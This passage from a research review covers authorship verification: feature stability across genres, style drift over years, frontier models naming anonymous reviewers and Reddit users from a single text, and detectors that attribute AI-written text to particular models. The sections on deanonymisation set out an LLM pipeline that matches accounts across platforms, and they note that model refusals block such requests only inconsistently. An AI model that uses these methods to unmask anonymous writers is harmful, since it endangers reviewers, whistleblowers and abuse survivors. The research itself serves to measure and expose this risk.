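| Llama 3, prompted | None | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| SELMA | None | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Gemma | Article and tweet | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemma | Two tweets | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| MSR | Two articles (cut-off only) | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

Gemma's F1 of 0.87 on mixed pairs is the highest so far on that test. A version trained only on pairs of tweets scored 0.86, so training on the exact combination of genres added only 0.01. Unlike an n-gram model, a large pretrained model therefore seems to learn something from tweets that also works for articles.

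SELMA is not a fair comparison, since it is a much smaller model without authorship training. Gemma may also have learned to use topic as a shortcut during fine-tuning, because a journalist keeps to one topic. That might also help explain why scores are higher than on AVShift, although the researchers mention another possibility, that models like Gemma saw mostly English text in pretraining.

### Features that stay stable between genres

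The researchers also measured how well each of XGBoost's features survives a change of genre. They compared how much a feature varies within one author's writing across genres with how much it varies between authors:

$$\text{stability}=1-\frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}}{\sigma_{\text{between}}+\varepsilon}$$

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If a feature varies by 0.2 within authors and by 0.8 between them, its stability is 0.75. A negative score means that the feature varies more with genre than with author.

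Across the three genres, 80% of the features had positive scores, with a mean of 0.22. But when the researchers plotted each author's features as one point per genre, the points grouped by genre rather than by author. Most individual features therefore carry some information about the author, but genre has a larger effect on the overall profile.

The most stable features include pairs of common words such as "nicht als" ("not as") and "zum Beispiel" ("for example"), some part-of-speech trigrams, and runs of exclamation marks. Many of the least stable are character 4-grams, and the researchers suggest that character patterns are more sensitive to genre. The examples point to storytelling in particular, as they include fragments of "hatte" ("had"), "sah" ("saw"), "er" ("he") and a quotation mark followed by "Ich" ("I"), all typical of past-tense stories with dialogue. Grieve's analysis of two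 newspaper columnists found that storytelling also affects the rates of function words.

The formula may overstate the stability of rare features. Suppose that only one author in 100 uses a word pair, and only in reviews. Its frequency varies for that author but not for the other 99, who never use it. If the within-author figure is a plain average over authors, the stability score is about 0.86.

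Stability also depends on the genres compared. Of the 100 most stable features for one combination of genres, between 5% and 27% were also in the top 100 for another. According to the table in *When Writing Style Drifts*, average stability was 0.31 between reviews and forum posts, 0.19 between stories and forum posts, and −0.06 between reviews and stories. This matches the order of difficulty for the models, though the paper's text gives the lowest figure to stories and forum posts. Either way, an analyst can't use one list of robust features for every change of genre.

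### Years between two texts

To test the effect of time, the researchers grouped pairs by how far apart the two texts were written, from under a year to between nine and ten years. Same-author and different-author pairs in each group have the same range of gaps, so guessing the dates doesn't help a verifier. They then tested the best model for each genre on pairs from that genre.

Scores fell in all three genres as the gap grew. On reviews, F1 dropped from 0.90 to 0.69, with much of the loss coming soon after the first year. On forum posts, it dropped from 0.76 to 0.68. The 21-point drop on reviews is much too large to be sampling noise, given 446 pairs in each group.

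Topics may have changed along with style. People take up new fandoms over the years, so two reviews written a month apart are more likely to mention the same characters than two written in different decades. The groups also contain different people, since only long-standing users can have texts nine years apart. Someone who joined at 15 may have changed more in that time than an adult would. The researchers also did not restrict these pairs to the original test authors, so some probably involve people from the models' training data, which could raise the scores.

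Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent yet Contextual*, followed the same authors across all time gaps, so the group did not change from one gap to the next. They modelled each author's style as one or more clusters, fitted to SADIRI's vectors for that author's first 50 documents, and measured how confidently the model recognised the author's later documents. Confidence fell sharply within two years on Reddit and on mailing lists. It fell less on Wikipedia's talk pages, where authors were harder to recognise from the start.

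Yadav and colleagues also asked why this happens. Authors might become less consistent, add new styles to their old ones, or move from one style to another. The researchers fitted new models to later runs of 50 documents. These models reliably recognised other documents from the same period and needed no more clusters than before. The researchers conclude that an author's style changes but stays about as consistent. If so, an analyst who can obtain recent reference texts can avoid much of the problem. The researchers acknowledge that their models may still pick up some topic, so part of the change could come from people moving between communities.

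Novelists' styles seem to change more slowly, or at least their longer texts provide more evidence. Cafiero, Ing and colleagues studied the six French novelists mentioned at the start in *I Am Too Old For This Style!* Their support vector machine lost about 14 points of confidence over fifteen years, but a version of the impostors method lost only four or five. Both methods used function words from passages of 5,000 words, about 27 times as long as the average AVShift review. These losses in confidence are not directly comparable with losses in F1.

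Cafiero and colleagues also report that late works are easier to recognise from early ones than the reverse, and suggest that authors add new habits without dropping old ones. The support vector machine showed this asymmetry for five of the six novelists. For Zola, its confidence across fifteen years was 0.892 when it used earlier works to recognise later ones and 0.779 in the other direction. But the impostors method showed an average difference of only 1.3 points, and the opposite pattern for Zola and Jules Verne. With six authors and few texts at the longest gaps, the evidence for the asymmetry is weak. The decline over time is much better supported, since it appears in French novels, German fan writing and English online posts.

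### The arrival of AI writing tools

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If many people then began writing with AI, their texts might have become more alike and harder to tell apart. To test this, the researchers divided AVShift into four periods: 2004–2010, 2011–2016, 2017–2022 and 2023–2025. They trained models on three periods and tested them on the remaining one, using the same number of pairs each time and texts no more than three years apart.

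Scores differed between periods, but the most recent period was not consistently harder. For stories, scores dropped most when the researchers held out texts from 2011–2016. For reviews, scores were highest on texts from 2023–2025. The researchers found no evidence of a shift caused by AI, but they did not know how many of the texts involved AI tools.

That gap matters because a large effect on a few texts would not show in the average. A verifier that is right about 80% of ordinary pairs but only 50% of pairs in which AI has rewritten a text would lose just 1.5 points of accuracy if 5% of the pairs were of the second kind. Each test had 1,374 pairs, so chance alone could move accuracy by about two points in either direction. The periods also differ in topic and text length.

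Experiments on individual texts do show that AI rewriting can have large effects. Wang describes a study by Malik and Awan in which heavy rewriting by a language model lowered LUAR's accuracy on blog posts by 66.5 percentage points, while a simple grammar corrector lowered it by 15. Heavy rewriting made no significant difference on news articles by journalists who each covered a fixed beat, and Malik and Awan attribute this to topic. Topic could also hide a loss of style in AVShift, because a writer's favourite fandom may still be recognisable after AI has changed the prose.

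The AI test in AVShift also compared recent texts only with other recent texts, although the dataset contains writing by the same people from before and after 2022. An investigator is more likely to have a suspect's old emails and a new message that AI may have polished.

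## Frontier language models that name a human author from one text

All the methods described so far compare a questioned text with other writing that an analyst supplies. The most capable language models of late 2026 can sometimes do without it, because their training data already include a great deal of writing by many people. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave such models a single text and asked who wrote it. They supplied no list of candidates, no samples of anyone's writing, and no search engine or other tools. (The paper also asks which AI system wrote a text.)

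### Six kinds of text

The 18,677 texts came from six sources:

- *ICML 2020 reviews*: 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for a machine-learning conference. Hal Daumé III, who helped to run both the conference and the study, did these tests alone so that his co-authors never saw the reviews.
- *Private reviews*: 398 reviews for other conferences by six people, four of them authors of the study. A third are meta-reviews, which sum up other reviewers' opinions.
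- *Public reviews*: 1,559 reviews from 47 journals outside AI, including 90 from *Nature* and its sister journals.
- *Papers*: 120 new papers on computational linguistics.
- *Stories*: 206 stories and novel excerpts by 187 authors, mostly from literary magazines.
- *Reddit comments*: 1,258 comments of at least 200 words by 870 users in 32 subreddits.

A model might name the right author only because the same text appeared with that name in its training data. This could not have happened with the first two sets, since the reviewers' identities were never public. The other four contain only texts published after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Desai and colleagues trust a release date more than a stated training cut-off, because companies keep training a model after the cut-off. By that standard, Opus 5.5 could not have trained on these public texts. The results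 on them for the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, are slightly less certain because, although its stated cut-off is June 2026, it was released about ten days after the researchers had finished collecting the texts.

The researchers removed bylines, bibliographies and acknowledgements, as well as Reddit comments that contained the user's own name, but left in-text citations. They also sent nearly all the texts through APIs instead of chat or coding apps. In an early run, a coding app had quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text by that person.

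An answer counted as correct only if the name or username matched. For papers, naming any co-author was enough, which makes that test easier. For the ICML reviews, the researchers also accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names. Strict matching would lower Fable 5.2's score on the reviews from 55.5% to 50.2%.

### Results

The table gives accuracy in per cent, leaving out the few texts on which a model gave no valid answer.

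| Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Private reviews | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Public reviews | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| Papers | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

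With no candidate list, random guessing would score almost zero. Fable 5.2 scored highest on every set, and on Reddit it named nearly twice as many authors as Opus 5.5, which was only seven weeks older.

Scores on public reviews were low overall but varied widely between groups. Fable 5.2 reached 78% on reviews from *Nature* and its sister journals, whose reviewers tend to be prominent. Pangram, a detector of AI-generated text, labelled 770 of the public reviews as AI-written, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of only 3.5% of those, compared with 45.4% of the reviews labelled as human. AVShift's averages showed no effect of AI writing tools, but in these reviews the tools seem to make the author much harder to identify. Reviewers who rely on AI may also be less well known, which could explain some of the gap.

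The models also stated their confidence in their answers, and Fable 5.2's confidence helped to show which of its answers were right. It stated a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers on the four public sets, and 87% of those answers were right. It gave a wrong name with a confidence of 80% or more in only 0.3% of all its answers on these sets. An investigator could therefore ignore the doubtful answers and still have many reliable ones. DeepSeek's stated confidence was useless for this purpose, because it averaged 43% while only 5% of its answers were right.

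### From published writing to private reviews

No model can have seen an ICML review next to its author's name, so Fable 5.2 must have named the reviewer from other material, most likely the person's papers, web pages and social media posts. The known writing and the questioned text are therefore from different genres, as in the PAN tests of 2022 and 2023, where no system did much better than chance.

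The two tasks differ in other ways, though. PAN's students were unknown to the public, and each system had only two texts to compare. The ICML reviewers are published researchers whose field is very well covered online. They also tend to review papers close to their own work, so the genre changes but the topic may hardly change, as with the journalists in CrossNews. The ICML result shows that knowledge of an author can transfer from one genre to another, but not that a frontier model could match an unknown student's essay to the same student's emails.

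### Accuracy depends on who the model knows

Fable 5.2 named the author of 79% of comments in r/cpp, a subreddit about the programming language C++, and 50% in r/ProgrammingLanguages, but only 13% in r/AskAnthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may train on more text from programming forums because it improves their models' coding. A few prolific users could also raise a subreddit's score, since the average subreddit supplied only about 39 comments. Across the whole Reddit set, Fable 5.2's accuracy was 31% when every comment counted equally and 24% when every user counted equally, because the most active users wrote more of the comments and were easier to name.

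Accuracy rose steeply with the amount a person had written. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 2% of comments by people who had posted nothing in that subreddit in the year to May 2026, and 69% of those by people with more than 500 posts and comments. For fiction, it identified the writer of 4% of stories by authors with no profile on the book site Goodreads, and of all 34 stories by authors whose books had at least 10,000 ratings there.

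The researchers also measured familiarity directly by giving a model only a person's name or username, asking it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3, and averaging two ratings. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 identified none of the reviewers it rated 0 and 76% of those it rated 3. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings separated the accounts it could identify from the others with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the accounts' recent activity.

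The next table shows the accuracy of two models, in per cent, above and below a rating of 1.5. Each paper is given the rating of its best-known author.

| Texts | Opus 5.5, below 1.5 | Opus 5.5, 1.5 or more | Argon, below 1.5 | Argon, 1.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.7 | 56.3 | 0.0 | 54.3 |
| Papers | 17.6 | 37.6 | 14.3 | 35.4 |
| *Nature*-family reviews | 37.5 | 61.8 | 29.4 | 74.0 |
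| Other public reviews | 2.5 | 29.4 | 4.4 | 38.6 |
| Private reviews | – | 41.2 | 6.9 | 48.2 |
| Reddit comments | 4.2 | 43.6 | 6.0 | 65.9 |

A comparison between genres can reverse when it is limited to authors familiar to the model. Over all texts, Opus 5.5 scored twice as high on private reviews as on stories. All six reviewers were familiar to the model, but only about a third of the stories were by familiar writers. On those stories it scored 56.3%, compared with 41.2% on the reviews, so the overall scores don't show that reviews reveal more about their authors.

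The ratings are imperfect, as Argon rated very few Reddit accounts as familiar, and more than half of its correct answers on Reddit were for accounts below the 1.5 cutoff. Well-known people may also write more distinctively or reveal more about themselves, so exposure in training may not be the only cause. Still, the pattern does not depend on a model rating its own familiarity, because Argon's ratings of the story writers predicted Opus 5.5's successes as well as Opus 5.5's own ratings did.

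More computation helped mainly with people who were slightly familiar to a model. On comments from 19 Reddit accounts in this group, Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 44% at the highest. For very familiar accounts, accuracy was about 90% at every setting. For unfamiliar accounts, it was zero at every setting except the highest, where it was 8%. A model that fails to name a person at its default setting may therefore still be able to identify them at a higher one.

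### How much is content and how much is style

The models had to list the observations behind each answer, and these usually mixed content with style. For one review in *Nature Sustainability*, Fable 5.2 cited the reviewer's self-description as mainly a wellbeing researcher, a specialist view of economic growth and happiness, and British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. According to its explanation, the subject narrowed the candidates to a few specialists and the language ruled out most of them. A sensible explanation like this can have little to do with how the model reached its answer, so tests that change the input are better evidence of what it relied on.

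Some clues to a writer's identity have nothing to do with style. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of the 106 public reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, and in 17% of the rest. Those 106 reviews make up 7% of the set but accounted for about a quarter of the correct answers.

Desai and colleagues also tested what a model could do with the topic alone. They gave Opus 5.5 information about 34 papers that Pangram labelled as human-written, and asked it for one junior and one senior researcher who might work on the problem. It named a co-author of 12% of the papers when given five keywords, and 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, it named a co-author of 76%. The rise from 53% to 76% does not measure the effect of style, because a full paper also contains more ideas and citations, and an abstract already contains some of the authors'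 phrasing.

The topic alone rarely identified the author of a public review. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer in 2.0% of cases when given the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, and in 28.4% when given the review. Many specialists could have reviewed any given paper, so the model needed something particular to the reviewer, such as a turn of phrase or a favourite objection.

Content is more useful for identifying an author when there is a short list of candidates. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models the titles and abstracts of new papers, with five expert candidates for each. The models could narrow the list to a few plausible authors even without stylistic and bibliographic cues. Gloire and Mitra conclude that researchers have recognisable ways of framing a problem. A method that masks topic words might leave these intact.

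In the most direct test, Desai and colleagues had Argon rewrite each text twice, with instructions to disguise the author's style and keep the meaning. The table shows accuracy in per cent before rewriting and the average afterwards.

| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 41.2 | 15.6 | 40.7 | 15.0 |
| Reddit comments | 16.8 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
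| Public reviews | 20.8 | 14.8 | 23.5 | 15.2 |
| Stories | 20.1 | 16.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Papers | 34.7 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 25.0 |

Frontier models kept about 80% to 90% of their original accuracy on paraphrased papers and stories, so they probably identify those authors mostly from content. On paraphrased Reddit comments and public reviews, they kept roughly two thirds. LUAR lost about 90% of its score on Reddit when Wang and colleagues paraphrased the texts. The paraphrasers and measures differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that frontier models rely much more on content than LUAR does.

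Private reviews are the exception, with a loss of more than 60%. They come from only six people, so this may not hold for reviewers in general. But they are the closest match to the ICML reviews, which Desai and colleagues did not rewrite, and they suggest that wording could matter a good deal to the 55% result. None of these figures cleanly separates style from content, because a paraphrase can keep the order in which someone makes their points and can also blur a detail that helps identify them.

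### Matching accounts with search and candidate pools

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, made deliberate use of content. Their method needs a pool of candidates but doesn't require the model to know anyone beforehand. In one experiment, they started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 users of the technology forum Hacker News. The users had linked the two accounts themselves, and the researchers removed names and links from the Hacker News side. The method has four steps:

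1. A language model summarises each user's comments as a biographical profile.
2. A vector search finds the 100 forum profiles most similar to the LinkedIn profile.
3. Language models choose the best of these, or none, and check the match.
4. The system keeps only the matches with a high confidence score.

At 99% precision, it found 45.1% of the accounts, compared with 4.4% without the third step and 0.1% for an older method that compared attributes such as employers and cities. Style can have played only a small part, because a LinkedIn profile is mostly a list of jobs and degrees, and the summaries discard most of a user's phrasing.

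A second experiment matched Reddit users' comments in a large film forum with their comments in smaller ones, using only the films they reviewed. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned a single film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. In another experiment, the researchers split Reddit users' histories into two parts separated by a year, and the system matched a third of the users among 10,000 candidates at 99% precision.

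Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts openly are probably easier to find than people who hide. They also suspect that Hacker News and Reddit are in most models' training data, but argue that memory alone can't explain their results, because more reasoning improved them. Desai and colleagues later weakened this argument by finding that more reasoning also improved accuracy when the model had only its memory and the text to work with.

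### Testing a model that may know the authors

The *Guardian* articles, PAN's fan fiction and many of the Reddit posts in earlier tests have been online for years, often next to the author's name. A frontier model that scores well on them may have memorised who wrote them. Testing on unpublished texts avoids this problem. Texts published after the model was trained also work, but only for that model, because later ones may have trained on them.

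Even if the texts in a test are new, a model may already know their authors. In a verification test, it could name the author of each text separately and check whether the names match. It would then do well on well-known people without comparing the texts, and its score would be little evidence of how well it does on authors it does not know.

The score can also depend on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar authors in a test. Opus 5.5 had an overall accuracy of 16.8% on the Reddit comments, about a third of which came from accounts it rated 1.5 or higher for familiarity. If its accuracy within each group stayed the same, it would score 32% on a test where such accounts wrote 70% of the comments, and 8% where they wrote 10%. Testers should therefore report results separately for familiar and unfamiliar authors, which takes only a few extra questions to the model. Otherwise, a difference between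 two genres may reflect how famous their writers are.

### What is at stake for anonymous writers

Peer reviewers, whistleblowers and survivors of abuse may depend on anonymity. Weinberg (2026) stresses in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* that people with a lot of writing online are especially exposed and cannot remove what a model has already learned. Methods like that of Lermen and colleagues extend the risk to people a model has not learned about. The web-searching version of their method cost $1 to $4 per person.

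Refusals offer inconsistent protection. Fable 5.2 gave no answer on 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used Anthropic's coding app, but on only 14 when they used the programming interface. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can block their kind of attack, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

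## Attributing AI-generated text to the model that wrote it

When the author is a language model, an experimenter can avoid many of the problems of studying human writers. There are only a few dozen plausible candidates, and each will write as much as the experimenter wants on any subject. The experimenter can therefore give every model the same prompts, so that topic does not reveal the author. However, companies replace their models every few months, which creates a new difficulty because a detector trained on one version then has to recognise the next.

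### New domains and new versions

*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents MAABench, a benchmark that measures the effect of both kinds of change. It contains about 228,500 texts by five model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. The researchers took details from human texts, such as the headline of a news article, and had a model from each family write 90 to 220 words based on them. The researchers discarded all five outputs if any of them failed a check on length and format.

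The training texts are news articles, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews written by one version of each model family, such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6. For the domain test, the same versions wrote patent abstracts and forum questions. For the version test, three later versions of each family, such as Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, wrote in the training domains. A final test changes both the domain and the version. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would give 20%.

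| Method | Same domains and versions | New domains | New versions | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 45.6 | 46.5 | 36.1 | 32.6 |
| Sniffer | 76.0 | 64.5 | 52.0 | 47.6 |
| DeTeCtive | 99.5 | 94.7 | 70.6 | 63.3 |
| DA-MTL | 99.6 | 95.3 | 71.1 | 65.0 |
| Idiosyncrasies | 99.6 | 95.0 | 72.0 | 65.3 |
| ATLAS | 99.7 | 98.0 | 84.3 | 74.3 |

Binoculars and Sniffer rely on how well other language models predict the text. The next three methods fine-tune a network to separate the families, and DeTeCtive does this with contrastive training, which LUAR also uses. ATLAS is Ko and colleagues' own method.

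The three fine-tuned networks scored four or five points lower on new domains and about 28 points lower on new versions. In the domain test, the models were also instructed to write as a patent specialist or a forum member, so even the small drop may not be due to domain alone.

Scores can drop much further on a new domain when the training data cover only one domain. Ko and colleagues also ran the methods on OpenTuringBench, an older benchmark of seven small open models, where the training texts are all news articles and the test texts are essays. DA-MTL fell from 99.9% to 62.2% and Idiosyncrasies from 89.9% to 41.1%, while ATLAS fell only from 99.8% to 95.7%. The wider range of training domains in MAABench probably explains part of the difference, although the two benchmarks also use different models.

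### How ATLAS works

ATLAS updates the old idea of building a language model of each candidate's writing:

1. Take a pretrained language model with seven billion parameters and leave its weights unchanged.
2. Add a small set of extra weights for each family, and train them to predict that family's texts one token at a time. Nothing in this training rewards telling the families apart.
3. Run the questioned text through the model once for each family, which gives every token a probability under each family.
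4. For each token *t*, give family *k* the score

$$r_{k,t}=\prod_{j\neq k}\min\left(\frac{p_k(y_t)}{p_j(y_t)},\,1\right)$$

5. Average the scores over all tokens and choose the family with the highest average.

The score is 1 when no other family gives the token a higher probability, and it can never exceed 1. This cap, which Ko and colleagues call clipping, limits the influence of any single token. Suppose that nine tokens of a ten-token text are twice as likely under family A as under family B, but the tenth is a thousand times as likely under B. Multiplying the probabilities favours B, because 1,000 is more than 2 to the power of 9, or 512. With clipping, A averages 0.90 and B averages 0.55. (The full method also averages in three milder versions of the score.)

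With 10,000 training texts per family, clipping raised ATLAS's accuracy on new versions from 78.2% to 82.8%. The best fine-tuned rival reached 68.8% with the same amount of data, so most of ATLAS's lead came from modelling each family's writing instead of learning to separate the families. A network that only has to separate five models can rely on a few cues that the next version may lack.

On new versions, ATLAS's most common mistake was attributing other models' texts to Claude. It did this with 32.5% of the Gemini texts and 13.7% of the GPT texts, and with 52.5% and 24.2% when the domain changed too. The choice of training versions may be partly responsible. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in 2026, while the other four training models date from 2024 and 2025. If recent models share some traits regardless of who makes them, ATLAS could have learned those traits as signs of Claude. A benchmark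 whose training versions all came from the same few months would avoid this problem.

### Naming the lab from memory

Desai and colleagues also asked the five models from their tests on human authors which AI model had written a text, again giving them only the text. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs, with 25 assignments of each kind. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

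| Model giving the answer | Lab, all texts | Lab, texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Lab, texts from the other eight | Exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8 | 97.5 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6 | 58.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1 | 28.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

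The three best models almost always recognised text from the three large labs. Opus 5.5 did so even for text from two models released after it, so something in a lab's style lasts from one version to the next. These results are far better than ATLAS's on new versions, but the tests differ. MAABench uses short texts, and its instructions ruled out headings, lists and other formatting.

Fable 5.2 named the exact model version for 64% of texts from the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same lab instead, probably because little writing by or about the newest models had had time to get into its training data.

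The 98% figures also make an answer of "Claude" or "GPT" look more reliable than it is, because they measure how often the models recognised a text from a large lab, not how often such an answer was right. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese open-weight models, to Claude.

Desai and colleagues suggest that this reflects distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic has accused the makers of both models of doing this with Claude. Desai and colleagues think most of the attributions of open-weight texts to Claude arose more simply, because a model names a familiar lab when it doesn't recognise the writer. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 seem to be exceptions, because the attributing models cited specific traits, such as dry wit, that they also cited for Claude's own texts but rarely for those of earlier Kimi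 and GLM models.

Ko and colleagues studied distillation with a version of ATLAS trained only on texts by GPT, Claude and Gemini. For each of six models with a known teacher, it attributed between 63% and 94% of texts to the teacher's family. Kimi K2.6 has no known teacher, but ATLAS attributed 85% of its texts to Claude. ATLAS could choose only among those three families, whereas Fable 5.2 could name any lab and correctly attributed 77% of Kimi K2.6's texts to its maker, Moonshot. Kimi K2.6 may therefore resemble Claude more than GPT or Gemini and still have a recognisable style of its own.

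### PAN's task on AI-generated text

Deciding whether a human or an AI wrote a text is easier than naming the model. On MAABench, ATLAS separated human from AI texts with an AUC above 0.99 even when both the domains and the versions were new. PAN's task uses less closely matched data and adds attempts to disguise the AI's style.

*Overview of the "Voight-Kampff" Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the task's 2025 edition. The human texts were mainly essays, news articles and nineteenth-century fiction, and 14 models wrote the AI counterparts. In the training data, about half of the fiction was AI-written, compared with 80% of the other texts, so genre alone gave some indication of whether a text was AI-written. In the test, some prompts told a model to write like a seven-year-old or to use an unusual word order.

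The strongest baseline was a support vector machine that used weighted counts of 1,000 short word sequences. Its mean score across the usual five PAN measures was 0.922. By the official count, eight of the 24 submitted systems beat it. One of those eight has the same published scores as the baseline, another matches it to three decimal places, and five lead by less than 0.01. Only the winning system, by Macko, was clearly better, at 0.989.

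This was hard to predict from validation scores. Voznyuk, Gritsai and Grabovoy (2025) report a mean of 99.95% on the validation data, but their system scored 0.924 on the test. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) reports that the baseline had scored 0.978 on validation.

Macko fine-tuned a language model with 14 billion parameters and chose the final version by its performance on 2,000 texts from 18 other datasets, rather than relying on PAN's validation data. The training data also included texts in which lookalike characters replaced some letters. Bevendorff and colleagues credit both steps, though no experiment separates their effects. The system still missed 42% of the automatically paraphrased texts.

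One part of the 2025 test used 22 human texts from varied sources, and the systems wrongly flagged 15% of them on average. Bevendorff and colleagues think the change of topic best explains these errors. But all the errors came from an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to language models, and two texts are too few to support a general conclusion about topic.

For 2026, PAN had the models imitate specific human authors. It announced that the test would include surprises such as new models and new ways of disguising text, but no new domains. In *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, Thorat (2026) reports second place with a mean of 0.974 and credits careful selection of training data for the system's performance on unfamiliar texts. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a system that uses no features tied to a particular AI model. In another PAN task that year, the same team had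 found that such features separated the training texts well but never appeared in texts from other domains.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, tested how well detectors trained on PAN's 2025 data work on other texts. Their second dataset, from a shared task at the COLING conference, has about 26 times as many training texts and covers at least a dozen domains, including peer reviews and scientific papers. They trained four classifiers on 30 measures of each text, such as the variety of its grammar and the number of paragraphs. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The last row gives the score a program would get by always answering "AI", calculated from the share of AI texts in each dataset.

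| Classifier | Trained on PAN, tested on PAN | Trained on PAN, tested on COLING | Trained on COLING, tested on COLING | Trained on COLING, tested on PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.34 | 76.59 | 76.79 | 78.05 |
| XGBoost | 96.94 | 67.23 | 78.53 | 78.56 |
| Random forest | 95.82 | 74.86 | 80.25 | 79.95 |
| Logistic regression | 95.48 | 76.53 | 75.50 | 82.84 |
| Always "AI" | about 78 | about 77 | about 77 | about 78 |

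XGBoost trained on PAN scored almost 30 points lower on COLING than on PAN, while the classifiers trained on COLING scored about as well on PAN as on COLING, or better. Pudasaini and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. COLING's variety may produce detectors that generalise better, and COLING may be a harder test on which any detector scores lower.

Comparing the classifiers on the same test set favours the second explanation. On PAN, the COLING-trained classifiers scored 13 to 19 points lower than the PAN-trained ones. On COLING, the PAN-trained classifiers scored at most 11 points lower than the COLING-trained ones, and logistic regression scored a point higher when trained on PAN. The COLING-trained classifiers therefore fell further behind on the other dataset, which is the opposite of what one would expect if variety in their training data had made them robust.

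As the last row of the table shows, every score except those for training and testing on PAN is within six points of the score for always answering "AI", or well below it. The COLING-trained classifiers may have seemed to hold up on PAN only because they had learned little to begin with. In a breakdown of 10,000 COLING test texts, the random forest wrongly labelled 74% of the human ones as AI.

That classifier relied most on the number of paragraphs. Among the texts it recognised, the human ones had a median of 17 paragraphs and the AI ones had a median of one. Paragraph breaks can depend on how the texts were collected and stored, so this feature is probably a shortcut. The classifiers trained on PAN relied mainly on the variety of parts of speech.

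Results on a third dataset, Ghostbuster, give mixed evidence on whether variety in the training data helps. The best single classifier trained on COLING averaged an F1 of 78.6, compared with 64.0 for the best one trained on PAN. But when Pudasaini and colleagues combined the four classifiers trained on each dataset, the PAN group scored 94.6 and the COLING group 87.1. A fair test of variety would use training sets of equal size and report AUC as well as F1.

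These failures occurred in small classifiers with hand-chosen features. Desai and colleagues gave frontier models texts from 24 datasets without training them for the task. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts. Many of these datasets were public before the models were trained, but accuracy was only slightly lower on newer stories. Carbon also flagged 0.5% of 812 newer news articles that the detector Pangram had labelled as human, though some of the flagged articles may have been AI-written.

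## What a diverse test dataset needs

No dataset described so far controls for every circumstance that could reveal an author's identity. The table compares the main datasets and *AuthBench*, a much larger collection that Cornell University researchers released in September 2026.

| Dataset | What varies | What stays fixed | What could still act as a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student corpus (CMCC) | Topic and genre, separately | The 21 writers and the six subjects | Pieces of one text share an occasion |
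| *Guardian* articles | Topic, or opinion articles against reviews | The 13 writers and the newspaper | Each writer's narrower interests within a topic |
| PAN fan fiction, 2018–2021 | Fandom | The kind of text | Related fandoms and favourite themes |
| PAN, 2022 and 2023 | Genre | A pool of 112 young native speakers | Texts that appear in both editions |
| Reddit conversations of Wegmann and colleagues | How close the strangers' posts are in subject | The same-author pairs and the platform | Two posts from one conversation usually have different authors |
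| CrossNews | Article or tweet | The writers and, for most of them, the topic | Each journalist's beat and newspaper |
| HIATUS | Genre and subject | The writers | Signs that someone wrote a text for the study |
| AVShift | Genre and the years between texts | The writers and the website | Favourite fandoms |
| Frontier-model tests of Desai and colleagues | Kind of text and how well known the author is | No candidate list or sample texts | What the model remembers about the author |
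| MAABench | Domain and model version | The model families and their source material | Traits that recent models share |
| *AuthBench* | Language, genre and length, mostly from one author to the next | The source of each author's texts | Language, website and passages from the same book |

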